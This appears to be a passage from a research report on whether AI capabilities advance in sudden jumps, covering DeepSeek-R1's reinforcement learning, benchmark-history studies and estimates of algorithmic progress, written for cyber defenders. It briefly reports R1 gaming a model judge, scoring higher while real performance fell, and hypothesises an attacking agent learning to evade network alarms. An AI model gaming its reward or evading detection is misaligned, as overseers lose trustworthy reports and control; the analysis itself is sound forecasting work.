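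Two safeguards keep any single step from changing the model too much. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm tries to maximise the average, over all the answers, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good answer has become somewhat more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit in that step. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The model has to drift far over a long training run, so Guo and colleagues periodically replace the reference copy with the latest model.

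DeepSeek researchers had already published this algorithm, group relative policy optimization, in 2024. It simplifies a method from 2017 that needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The newer algorithm compares answers with each other instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

Guo and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods. They tried rewarding each correct step of the working, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was right. They also tried the tree search behind AlphaGo, but a text can continue in far more ways at each point than a board game has moves, and the team could not train a network to judge half-finished answers well enough to guide the search. The method that succeeded was simpler than either, so an outsider who expected AlphaGo's method to carry over to language would have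 been following the wrong line of research.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The average human contestant scored 37.8%. The run took about 198 hours, or a little over eight days, on 512 chips. It cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, according to the supplement. That excludes the base model, which had cost DeepSeek several million dollars at the same assumed price.

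R1-Zero's working was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable working. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on example answers, including some for ordinary tasks such as writing. R1 was much more useful as an assistant than R1-Zero but only slightly better at mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME compared with 77.9%. Nearly all of the mathematical gain came from the eight-day run.

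### How big was the jump?

The score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over one model's training run. The chart's horizontal axis shows training steps, and any model that learns something in training will have a steep line on such a chart. Whether AI as a whole jumped depends on how R1 compares with the systems that existed before it.

The base model is a poor starting point for the comparison because nobody would have used it to answer exam questions. DeepSeek had already turned the same base into a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2%. R1 scored about 41 points higher than V3, while R1-Zero gained 62 points over the base. But the smaller figure may understate the new method's effect. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it said it had passed on some of an early R1 model's reasoning ability to V3, so V3's score already includes part of that effect.

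V3 may also have scored higher because it had seen some of the questions, or paraphrases of them, in training. The team removed about six million mathematical texts from the pre-training data because they overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. It therefore tested the models on an AIME exam from 2025, set after their training. V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 (22%) and R1 averaged 11.3 (75%), a gap of 53 percentage points. Fifteen questions is a small test, and the exam may have been harder than the 2024 ones, but the result makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain R1's lead.

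Some of the increase came from letting the model write longer answers. For the first 8,200 steps, the team cut off each answer at 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then doubled the limit, and the score and answer length both jumped. R1-Zero's score is 71.0% in the January 2025 preprint and 77.9% in the later version, which suggests that training with the higher limit added roughly seven of the 62 points.

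The change in the length limit also complicates a finding about how reasoning develops. The team counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in R1-Zero's answers and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues infer from this that certain kinds of reflection emerge at particular stages. But the last increase roughly coincides with the doubling of the limit, and longer answers contain more words of every kind.

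Longer answers can't account for the whole improvement. On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 used 8,793 tokens of working on average and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o used 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A model can also use more tokens through majority voting, in which it answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts. Sixteen answers from GPT-4o use more tokens than one from R1, yet voting among them hardly raised its score. On AIME 2024, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting helps more when a model is often right, and it raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 questions.

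The comparison with o1 matters most because it shows whether R1 advanced the state of the art. The figures below come from the supplement, where the o1 scores are those reported by OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
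| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 beats o1 on AIME 2024 by 0.6 points, less than a fifth of one question. It trails o1 in science and factual recall, and on the 2025 AIME it scored 75% to o1's 80%. R1 therefore barely moved the frontier. It did show that a second company could reproduce the jump within about four months, and DeepSeek published both the method and the trained model, while OpenAI had published neither. This matters to defenders because it determines how soon attackers can run such a model on their own machines.

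o1's jump is hard to convert into years of progress because AIME 2024 was less than a year old when o1 appeared, so there was no earlier trend to compare it with. Older mathematics benchmarks have a longer history, but V3 already scored 90.2% on MATH-500, the one in the supplement, which left R1 little room to improve.

The table also shows that R1's jump was narrow. Compared with V3, R1 gained nearly 900 rating points in programming contests but only about seven percentage points in repairing real software. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking a change to a large program takes a long time, which slows the training down. This suggests that a clear success or failure may not be enough for training hacking agents, because a model gets far fewer chances to learn when each attempt takes an hour to check than when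 it is doing sums.

The team had less success when it could not check answers by rule. In one experiment, it used another model to judge how helpful the answers were. The judge's scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell, because R1 had learned to give answers that scored higher without being better. A jump of this kind therefore seems most likely in fields where a program can easily and reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

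### Does the method need a large model?

Early in the project, Guo and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The team saw gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and it advises others to start with a large model.

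In another experiment in the same supplement, however, reinforcement learning did improve a small model. The team applied about 10,000 steps of it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own finished version. The two experiments are consistent if the benefit depends on how often the starting model gets a question right rather than on its size, because extra training in mathematics can give a small model enough correct answers to learn from.

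If a model answers a certain type of question correctly 16% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one of 16 answers is right and the training has something to reinforce. That chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 2% at 0.1%. A base model that improves gradually from year to year could therefore make reinforcement learning go from nearly useless to very effective in a short time.

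This gives Zhuo and colleagues a better argument than the one they make. A method that fails on current models can work on later ones, even if nobody improves the method. The failure of reinforcement learning on small models in early experiments was weak evidence that it would fail on larger ones. Defenders should give similarly little weight to reports that some way of training hacking agents "doesn't work".

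The team also fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with R1. One with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9% on AIME 2024, well above GPT-4o, and one with 32 billion reached 72.6%. A model of that larger size trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 47.0%. So it took a large model to produce the ability, but much smaller ones could soon acquire most of it by imitation.

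### New ability, or ability the model already had?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thinks much depended on the base model. He says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the model makes a number of guesses, and if all of them are wrong, there is no signal to learn from. On this view, reinforcement learning can make the right answer the most likely one if it is already among the base model's likely guesses.

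He also doubts that the written reasoning shows how the model reaches its answers. The reward depends on the final answer, so when an answer is right, training reinforces everything the model wrote before it, including dead ends.

Guo and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that developers can unlock it with hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. They also think the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many solutions to mathematical problems, including some written by OpenAI's models. They ran the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B partly to address this worry. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before o1 came out, so it could not have learned from o1's answers. Reinforcement learning still improved it.

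Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. Training that raises pass@1 from 1% to 90% makes the model far more reliable on that problem, but the model could already solve it before training, given enough attempts.

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with hundreds of attempts, so the training had made some problems easier to solve and put others out of reach. However, small models that learned from a stronger model's answers became able to solve problems that they could not solve before.

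Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the following month that such training had usually been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. However, DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model on R1's answers, so it is hard to tell which abilities the extra training created and which the model had already learned from R1.

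In another reply, from June 2025, Wen and colleagues questioned the measure itself. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning sound. By that standard, the trained model kept its lead however many attempts they allowed. The result depends on how well the judge can spot bad reasoning, but it weakens the claim that base models could already solve the problems.

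Later experiments used artificial tasks so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had already seen. In September 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model could then handle longer combinations it had not practised. In December, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (who was not involved in the Tsinghua study) found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when pre-training had left it room to improve and the practice tasks were just beyond what it could already manage. Tasks that were much too easy or much too hard added little.

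By the end of 2025, the evidence favoured a middle view, that reinforcement learning can combine skills into new ones only if the base model already has them, and that short training runs mostly make the model more reliable. R1-Zero's training run was long, so it may have done both. The direct test would be to give V3-Base hundreds of attempts at each AIME question and see which ones it never solved. The supplement reports a pass@64 of 90.0% for R1 on AIME 2024, or 27 of the 30 questions, but its table comparing the base model with R1 has no AIME score for the base model.

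The answer affects how sudden the change would look to the attacker Zhuo and colleagues describe, who can tolerate many failures. If a model can already break into a certain type of system in one attempt in a hundred, that attacker needs about 100 attempts on average. Training that raises the success rate to one in two reduces this to two attempts. An evaluator who allows only one attempt would see the success rate leap from 1% to 50%, while the attacker could already break in and would now need far fewer attempts. Evaluators who let models try many times could therefore get some warning of such a leap if the training makes existing abilities more reliable, but not if it creates new ones.

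### How far one result supports a claim about history

R1 is good evidence for the mechanism Zhuo and colleagues describe. Further training of the same base model, at a small additional cost, took it from worse than the average AIME contestant to far better in about eight days. The approach also spread quickly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, calls the model "quite influential" among researchers who apply reinforcement learning to language models.

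The paper is much weaker evidence for stagnation followed by a jump. DeepSeek had released V3, which it described as a large advance, only a month before R1, and OpenAI had announced o1 four months before R1. R1 would have looked like a sudden leap only to someone who tracked open-weight models alone. People following the best systems would have seen it as confirmation that the new method worked elsewhere. The ARC Prize results for o3 would have been a better citation, since they at least follow several years of low scores.

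Even the o3 results would show only that the pattern can occur. That would disprove the claim that AI always advances smoothly, but Zhuo and colleagues make a claim about what usually happens. To support it, they would need to know how many benchmarks stalled and then jumped, how many stalled and stayed flat, and how many rose steadily throughout.

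## How common are stalls followed by jumps?

To measure how often AI stalls and then jumps, researchers need a list of benchmarks that nobody chose for their jumps. Ott and colleagues came closest, sorting hundreds of benchmarks by the shape of their progress over time. Others have counted benchmarks on which the best models are tied, or looked for huge jumps in other technologies. The results range from 8% to nearly half, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

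### The shapes of benchmark histories

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. They gathered 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, with scores up to the middle of 2021. Most had too little history to show a pattern, and only about half had results from three or more dates. The team therefore kept only trajectories (the successive record scores on one benchmark under one scoring rule) with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the original benchmarks.

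To compare the trajectories, the team first filled in a value for every day by carrying the last record forward until somebody beat it. They then rescaled each trajectory's scores to run from 0 to 1 and brought all the trajectories to the same length. They grouped the trajectories with a self-organising map, a simple kind of neural network. The map starts with a few randomly drawn model curves. At each step, the program takes one real trajectory, finds the closest model curve and moves that curve a little towards the trajectory. After 50,000 steps, each trajectory joins the group of its nearest model curve.

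The team ended up with three groups.

| Shape | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The pattern that Zhuo and colleagues describe therefore occurs in somewhat more than a fifth of the trajectories, but continuous growth is about twice as common. Ott and colleagues even use ImageNet, the benchmark that made AlexNet famous, as their example of continuous growth.

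The 22% figure is rough, partly because of the rescaling. Records of 10, 12, 14, 15 and 60% on one benchmark become 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.1 and 1, and so do records of 70, 70.2, 70.4, 70.5 and 75% on another. A final gain of 45 points then looks the same as one of 4.5 points, so the clustering shows when most of the improvement arrived but not how much there was. Eight flat months on a one-year benchmark also look the same as eight flat years on a twelve-year one.

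Short trajectories can look like bursts by chance. A trajectory with five records has only four gains. If one gain is much larger than the others and is equally likely to come at any point, it will come last a quarter of the time, and the curve will look like a stall followed by a jump. The map also assigns every trajectory to one of the three groups, even if it resembles none of them. Ott and colleagues conclude that gains on specific tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern.

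Missing results also create false stalls. Suppose a benchmark's best score rises by five points every four months for two years. If the website recorded only the last of those six gains, the history would show two flat years and then a jump of 30 points. To estimate how much was missing, the team picked 20 datasets at random and checked 365 of the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. Fourteen of the 365 reported a record that the website should have held, which implies about 291 such papers in all. The website had 95 of them, or a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths, but even at the high end many steps are missing.

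The count also treats related results as separate. Researchers often score the same test in several ways, so each benchmark has 1.65 trajectories on average. A single new model that improves accuracy will usually improve the related measures too, so it can add two or three bursts to the total. The 241 bursts come from at most 37% of the 654 benchmarks, and possibly from a much smaller share.

Most of these problems make bursts look more common than they are. So does requiring at least five records, which excludes benchmarks that stalled early and never recovered. The cut-off date makes bursts look less common, because a benchmark that was flat in 2021 and took off in 2023 counts as flat. Stalls followed by bursts seem to be common in individual benchmarks, though most don't show them, and the exact figure of 22% is not reliable.

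### How many flat benchmarks are really stalled?

Defenders who see progress stall need to know how often stalls end in a jump. We can estimate this roughly from the clustering. If all 378 trajectories that rose early and then changed little were stalls, 619 trajectories had a long flat stretch, and 241 of them (39%) ended in a burst. But some of the 378 had reached the benchmark's ceiling, and researchers had lost interest in others. Leaving those out raises the share. For example, it would be 56% if half of the 378 had hit a ceiling. These percentages are only as reliable as the clustering, but they suggest that a stall below the ceiling is a poor reason to expect another stall next year.

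Akhtar and colleagues tried to separate saturation from stagnation, a distinction that matters for this estimate. They reviewed 61 reports on new models that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. The team kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others, such as tests in languages other than English, to fill gaps. The final list had 60 benchmarks, between one month and nine and a half years old.

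The saturation index was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of them. The index mainly measures how close the top five scores are to each other, so it can be high whether or not those scores are near the ceiling. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. LiveBench, whose creators keep replacing its questions so that models can't have memorised them, has an index of 0.99, but its top scores were only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but it is still counted among the 29.

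Even at 79%, bunching doesn't prove that progress has stopped. If five companies' models scored between 60% and 62% one year and between 75% and 77% the next, the index would be high in both years, although the frontier had risen by 15 points. Companies that copy each other's methods quickly would produce this pattern. The index measures how close competitors' scores are, so only a history of scores can show whether they are improving.

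The number of benchmarks that count as saturated also depends heavily on how the index treats test size. The index uses the square root of the number of questions, so MATH-500 counts as a test of about 22 questions, and a one-point gap looks like noise. If all 500 questions counted, MATH-500's index would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14, which the study would class as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, fewer than one in five stayed in the same class. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore useful for judging which of two benchmarks is more crowded, but the "nearly half" figure depends on how the index counts questions.

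The same choice affects one of the study's main explanations. Akhtar and colleagues find that larger tests are less saturated and recommend that designers write more questions. Larger tests do separate models better, but the formula for the index includes the number of questions, so a larger test gets a lower index even when the scores are the same.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to have a high index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had one, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. Top scores are therefore often close together even on fairly new benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit.

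Because the study records each benchmark only once, it can't show how many stalls ended. Akhtar and colleagues say future work should follow leaderboards continuously to tell lasting saturation from temporary plateaus. Until someone does that, the older clustering by Ott and colleagues remains the best available count, though its data end before most of today's language models existed.

### Jumps worth a century

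AI Impacts looked for much larger jumps, across technology as a whole. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once in at least one measure. One was the Pyramid of Djoser. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and the pyramid raised it to 62.5 metres. Another was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. Before it, messages went by ship and took over a week. A third was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

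The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas (the opening of Grace's article gives 37). Twelve of the trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. This share is an upper bound on how common jumps are, because the team searched for jumps and at one point offered a bounty for suggestions.

The frequency also depends heavily on the unit. It is 32% per trend, 1.4% per new record and about 0.1% per trend per year. An AI benchmark with ten new records a year would have about a 13% chance of a century-sized jump each year based on the rate per record, but only about a 0.1% chance based on the rate per year. Neither figure is a sensible forecast for AI, but anyone who cites "the base rate" has to choose between them, and that choice affects the result more than any refinement of the data.

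Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him four in 50, or 8%.

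Sempere's estimate of a third is a quick judgement and could easily be off by a factor of two. Eight of his technologies were also in the earlier investigation, which had found a large, clear jump in three of them. That fits his estimate, but eight cases are too few to settle it. His estimate may also be too high because Wikipedia's editors are more likely to list inventions that changed things dramatically than those that improved by 2% a year. For AI itself, he suggested about 30%, but said he had not reached this number in a principled way.

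One reason to expect fewer century-sized jumps in AI benchmarks than in these lists is that benchmark scores have a maximum. If a benchmark's best score is 40% and has been rising by two points a year, the largest possible jump is 60 points, or 30 years of progress. Pyramids and bombs have no such limit. Grace notes that neither of the two AI trends in the investigation, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. The ImageNet result partly reflects how AI progresses and partly the fact that error rates can't fall below zero.

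How often jumps occur also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts distinguishes a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, from its performance at the job people want it for. The 16 product features it studied averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more. The six measures of product performance averaged 0.3, and none was as large as a century. A feature can jump when one person decides to pursue it. The *Great Eastern* was far bigger than any earlier ship because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted it to be, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. The German army accepted poor accuracy and a small payload to get range and frighten Parisians.

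Developers compete hard on the best-known AI benchmarks, so those scores are more like performance than like features. Hacking ability could be different. If a company trains a model mainly to write software, and the model also gets better at breaking software, its hacking ability is a by-product of decisions made for other reasons. That ability might jump when the company changes its training, or when someone decides to train for hacking directly.

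The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. This may be the most useful finding for defenders, though Grace calls it a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. The years after AlexNet fit the pattern well. A defender who has just seen a sudden gain should expect faster progress in the next few years than in the last few.

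### Single tasks and general capability

Some plans for making AI safe depend on large jumps being rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable systems, relies on "approximate continuity". This is the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually.

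If the assumption holds, DeepMind can test its safeguards on each generation of models and find mistakes before they become dangerous. It can also plan for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring and leave more distant ones for later. Shah and colleagues give an extreme example of a jump that would defeat this approach, a single step from chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They correctly observe that AI progress has not looked like that, but a smaller jump could still catch a hospital or a software company unprepared.

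The assumption also covers only general capability, so a jump on one task need not contradict it. If a measure of general capability averages the scores on 50 tasks, a sudden 40-point rise on one of them raises the average by only 0.8 points. For the same reason, Grace suspects that narrow trends are jumpier than broad ones. The top speed of one make of car, for example, should be more erratic than the top speed of all cars. She isn't sure the idea holds, because the slope of a broad trend can change sharply when a new kind of technology overtakes the old one, as rockets did with altitude records.

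Averaging also works only if the jumps come at different times. Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first result)

In language processing, they found that these shares were modest until 2018 and that the large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language ability may have improved in general while benchmark scores still had room to rise. They also note that methods spread between fields, as researchers first used image networks on text and later used text networks on images. If ten of the 50 tasks jumped by 40 points together, the average would rise by eight points, so the jump would also be visible in general capability.

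The continuity assumption also ties progress to inputs such as research effort, not to dates. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research by doing much of it, and they explicitly set no limit on how fast capabilities might then rise in calendar time. Suppose capability keeps responding to research effort as it always has, but automation multiplies that effort by twelve. Twelve years of progress at the old pace would arrive in one year. By the formula that AI Impacts uses, this is a discontinuity of 11 years, enough to count as substantial. The continuity assumption would still hold, but that would not help a hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its servers.

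The best objection to relying on continuity is that smooth progress in an ability can suddenly change what people can do with it once it passes a threshold. Grace gives the example of aeroplanes. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross the Atlantic because its range was only hundreds of feet. Aircraft gradually gained speed and range over the next 16 years, but the extra speed had no effect on Atlantic crossings until the range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts the jump in the speed of carrying a weapon across the ocean at 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

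An AI system could cross a threshold in the same way. A certain attack might require an agent to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and then move through a network without setting off alarms. If the agent always sets off the alarms, improvements in the other two skills help the attacker little. Once it learns to avoid them, even clumsily, the attacker benefits from every earlier improvement, even though the agent's general capability has risen no faster than before.

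Shah and colleagues do plan for thresholds. For each dangerous capability, they want to define the level at which somebody could misuse it, tie that level to a test score, and forecast when models will reach it so that safeguards are ready in time. Because powerful AI may arrive soon, they also favour measures that a company could put in place quickly. This plan is reasonable if testers know which ability is holding attackers back, and weakest where nobody thought to test for that ability. The Atlantic missile shows that the missing ability can sometimes be identified in advance. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the ocean, so anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted an enormous jump in speed when rockets first made the crossing. But an observer who had charted only the speed of ships and bombers would have had no warning.

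### One jump counted four ways

These studies would disagree about the same event, though none of them would be wrong. On a hypothetical benchmark of 400 hacking problems, the best score climbs two points a year, from 20% in 2018 to 28% in 2022. Nobody sets a new record for three years, and then in 2025 a model scores 60%.

Ott and colleagues would put this trajectory among the 22% they clustered as changing little and then rising in a burst. By AI Impacts' method, the 32-point gain equals 16 years of progress at the earlier rate. Three years had passed, so the discontinuity is 13 years. That is substantial, but much less than the century that Sempere's 8% and Grace's 32% refer to.

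Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index would depend on when it was measured. If the five best models scored between 26% and 28% in 2024, the index would be 0.98, and the benchmark would be among the nearly half of benchmarks that count as highly saturated, even though 72% of its problems were unsolved. If the fifth-best model scored 30% just after the breakthrough, the index would be 0.02.

If a measure of general capability averaged this benchmark with 49 others, the jump would raise it by less than two-thirds of a point, so Shah and colleagues would have no reason to give up their assumption of continuity. But for someone whose security depended on AI being bad at this kind of problem, the danger would have seemed to stop growing for three years before a model solved more than twice as many problems as any before it.

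## Do the gains come from rare new algorithms or from more computing power?

Zhuo and colleagues attribute sudden advances to new architectures, algorithms and systems. A rival explanation is more computing power, which would make progress easier to predict because companies pay for chips and data centres well before they train anything on them. Planners could then extrapolate from spending, which they can't do for the date of a discovery. The two causes are hard to separate because the most important discovery of the past decade became more valuable the more computing power its users had.

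### Measuring a method in units of compute

Researchers compare the two causes by estimating how much extra compute would match the improvement from a better method. Suppose method A reaches a given performance with C training operations, and a newer method A′ reaches the same performance with C/f(C). Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A. If A needs 10²⁰ operations and A′ needs 10¹⁹, the gain is ten.

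The gain from a new algorithm can change with the amount of compute used. A better training schedule might save a third of the compute at every scale, a constant gain of 1.5 times. Another method's gain might be 7 times at 10¹⁶ operations and several hundred times at 10²². Such a method is called a scale-dependent innovation, and a single figure for its gain means little unless we also know the amount of compute.

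"Method" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) and the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results on a few standard collections of English text and found about 231 models with all the information they needed. Each result gives the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Slightly simplified, the equation they fitted was

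loss = A ÷ (N × e^(aY))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bY))^β

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text and Y is the number of years since a fixed starting date. The exponential terms make each parameter and each word of text count for more in later years, and a and b set how fast. From the fitted values, Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

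The figure of 22,000 is roughly that pace extended over the ten years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute developers used grew about a millionfold in the same period, so on a logarithmic scale, growth in compute contributed somewhat more than better methods. They call the extrapolation naive and point out that no gain as large as 10,000 appears in their data.

The equation also assumes steady progress, which Zhuo and colleagues dispute. It would give a smooth rate of improvement even if all the improvements had come in one burst. Ho and colleagues did test whether the rate changed once, at the start of a given year between 2016 and 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, when the transformer appeared, and small differences for the other years they tried. They warn that they had too little data to detect modest changes.

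*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. The equation assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better methods than others, and this affects how much compute they choose to use. If better methods lead laboratories to use less compute, the fitted equation will underestimate how useful compute is, and so overestimate how much compute the better methods saved. If better methods lead them to use more, the equation will err in the opposite direction.

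Anson Ho accepts the criticism in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. He writes that progress could be up to nine times slower than his study estimated. The other estimates he reviews range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also takes the reverse approach, estimating how much capability rises each year for a given amount of compute. Its estimates differ by a factor of 16, and it had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

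### Retraining the old methods

Historical records can't show which improvements mattered, because developers adopted new methods and bought more compute at the same time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore trained old and new designs side by side in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where a 22,000-fold gain could have come from.

Before 2017, the leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can use every earlier word directly, so it can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

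Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component at a time to see how much it contributes. They put older components back into a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. A modern optimiser reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, a better way of marking each word's position by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the rule for how strongly each unit responds) by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training, made less than 5% difference.

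These gains shrink when combined. Multiplying the separate results predicts a 3.55-fold loss from putting back four old components at once, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. Ablations therefore exaggerate what each component contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

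Even with generous allowances from other studies for improvements the experiments could not test, such as better training text, the total at this small scale was about 76. That is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

The rest might come from gains that grow with scale. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached for a given amount of compute:

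LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text can't be predicted with certainty. Ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss by 19% for a transformer but by only 14% for an LSTM. The LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to get the same 19% cut, so its disadvantage grows 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute increases tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two at two loss levels. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the higher loss and 29 times as much to reach the lower one, which takes more compute for both.

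Later refinements of the transformer barely changed how fast it improved with scale. An early-style transformer had a scaling exponent of −0.089, almost exactly the same as a modern one's.

Another scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any additional compute into size. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after the team's model, Chinchilla. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make the model 29 times larger and give it 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would grow tenfold.

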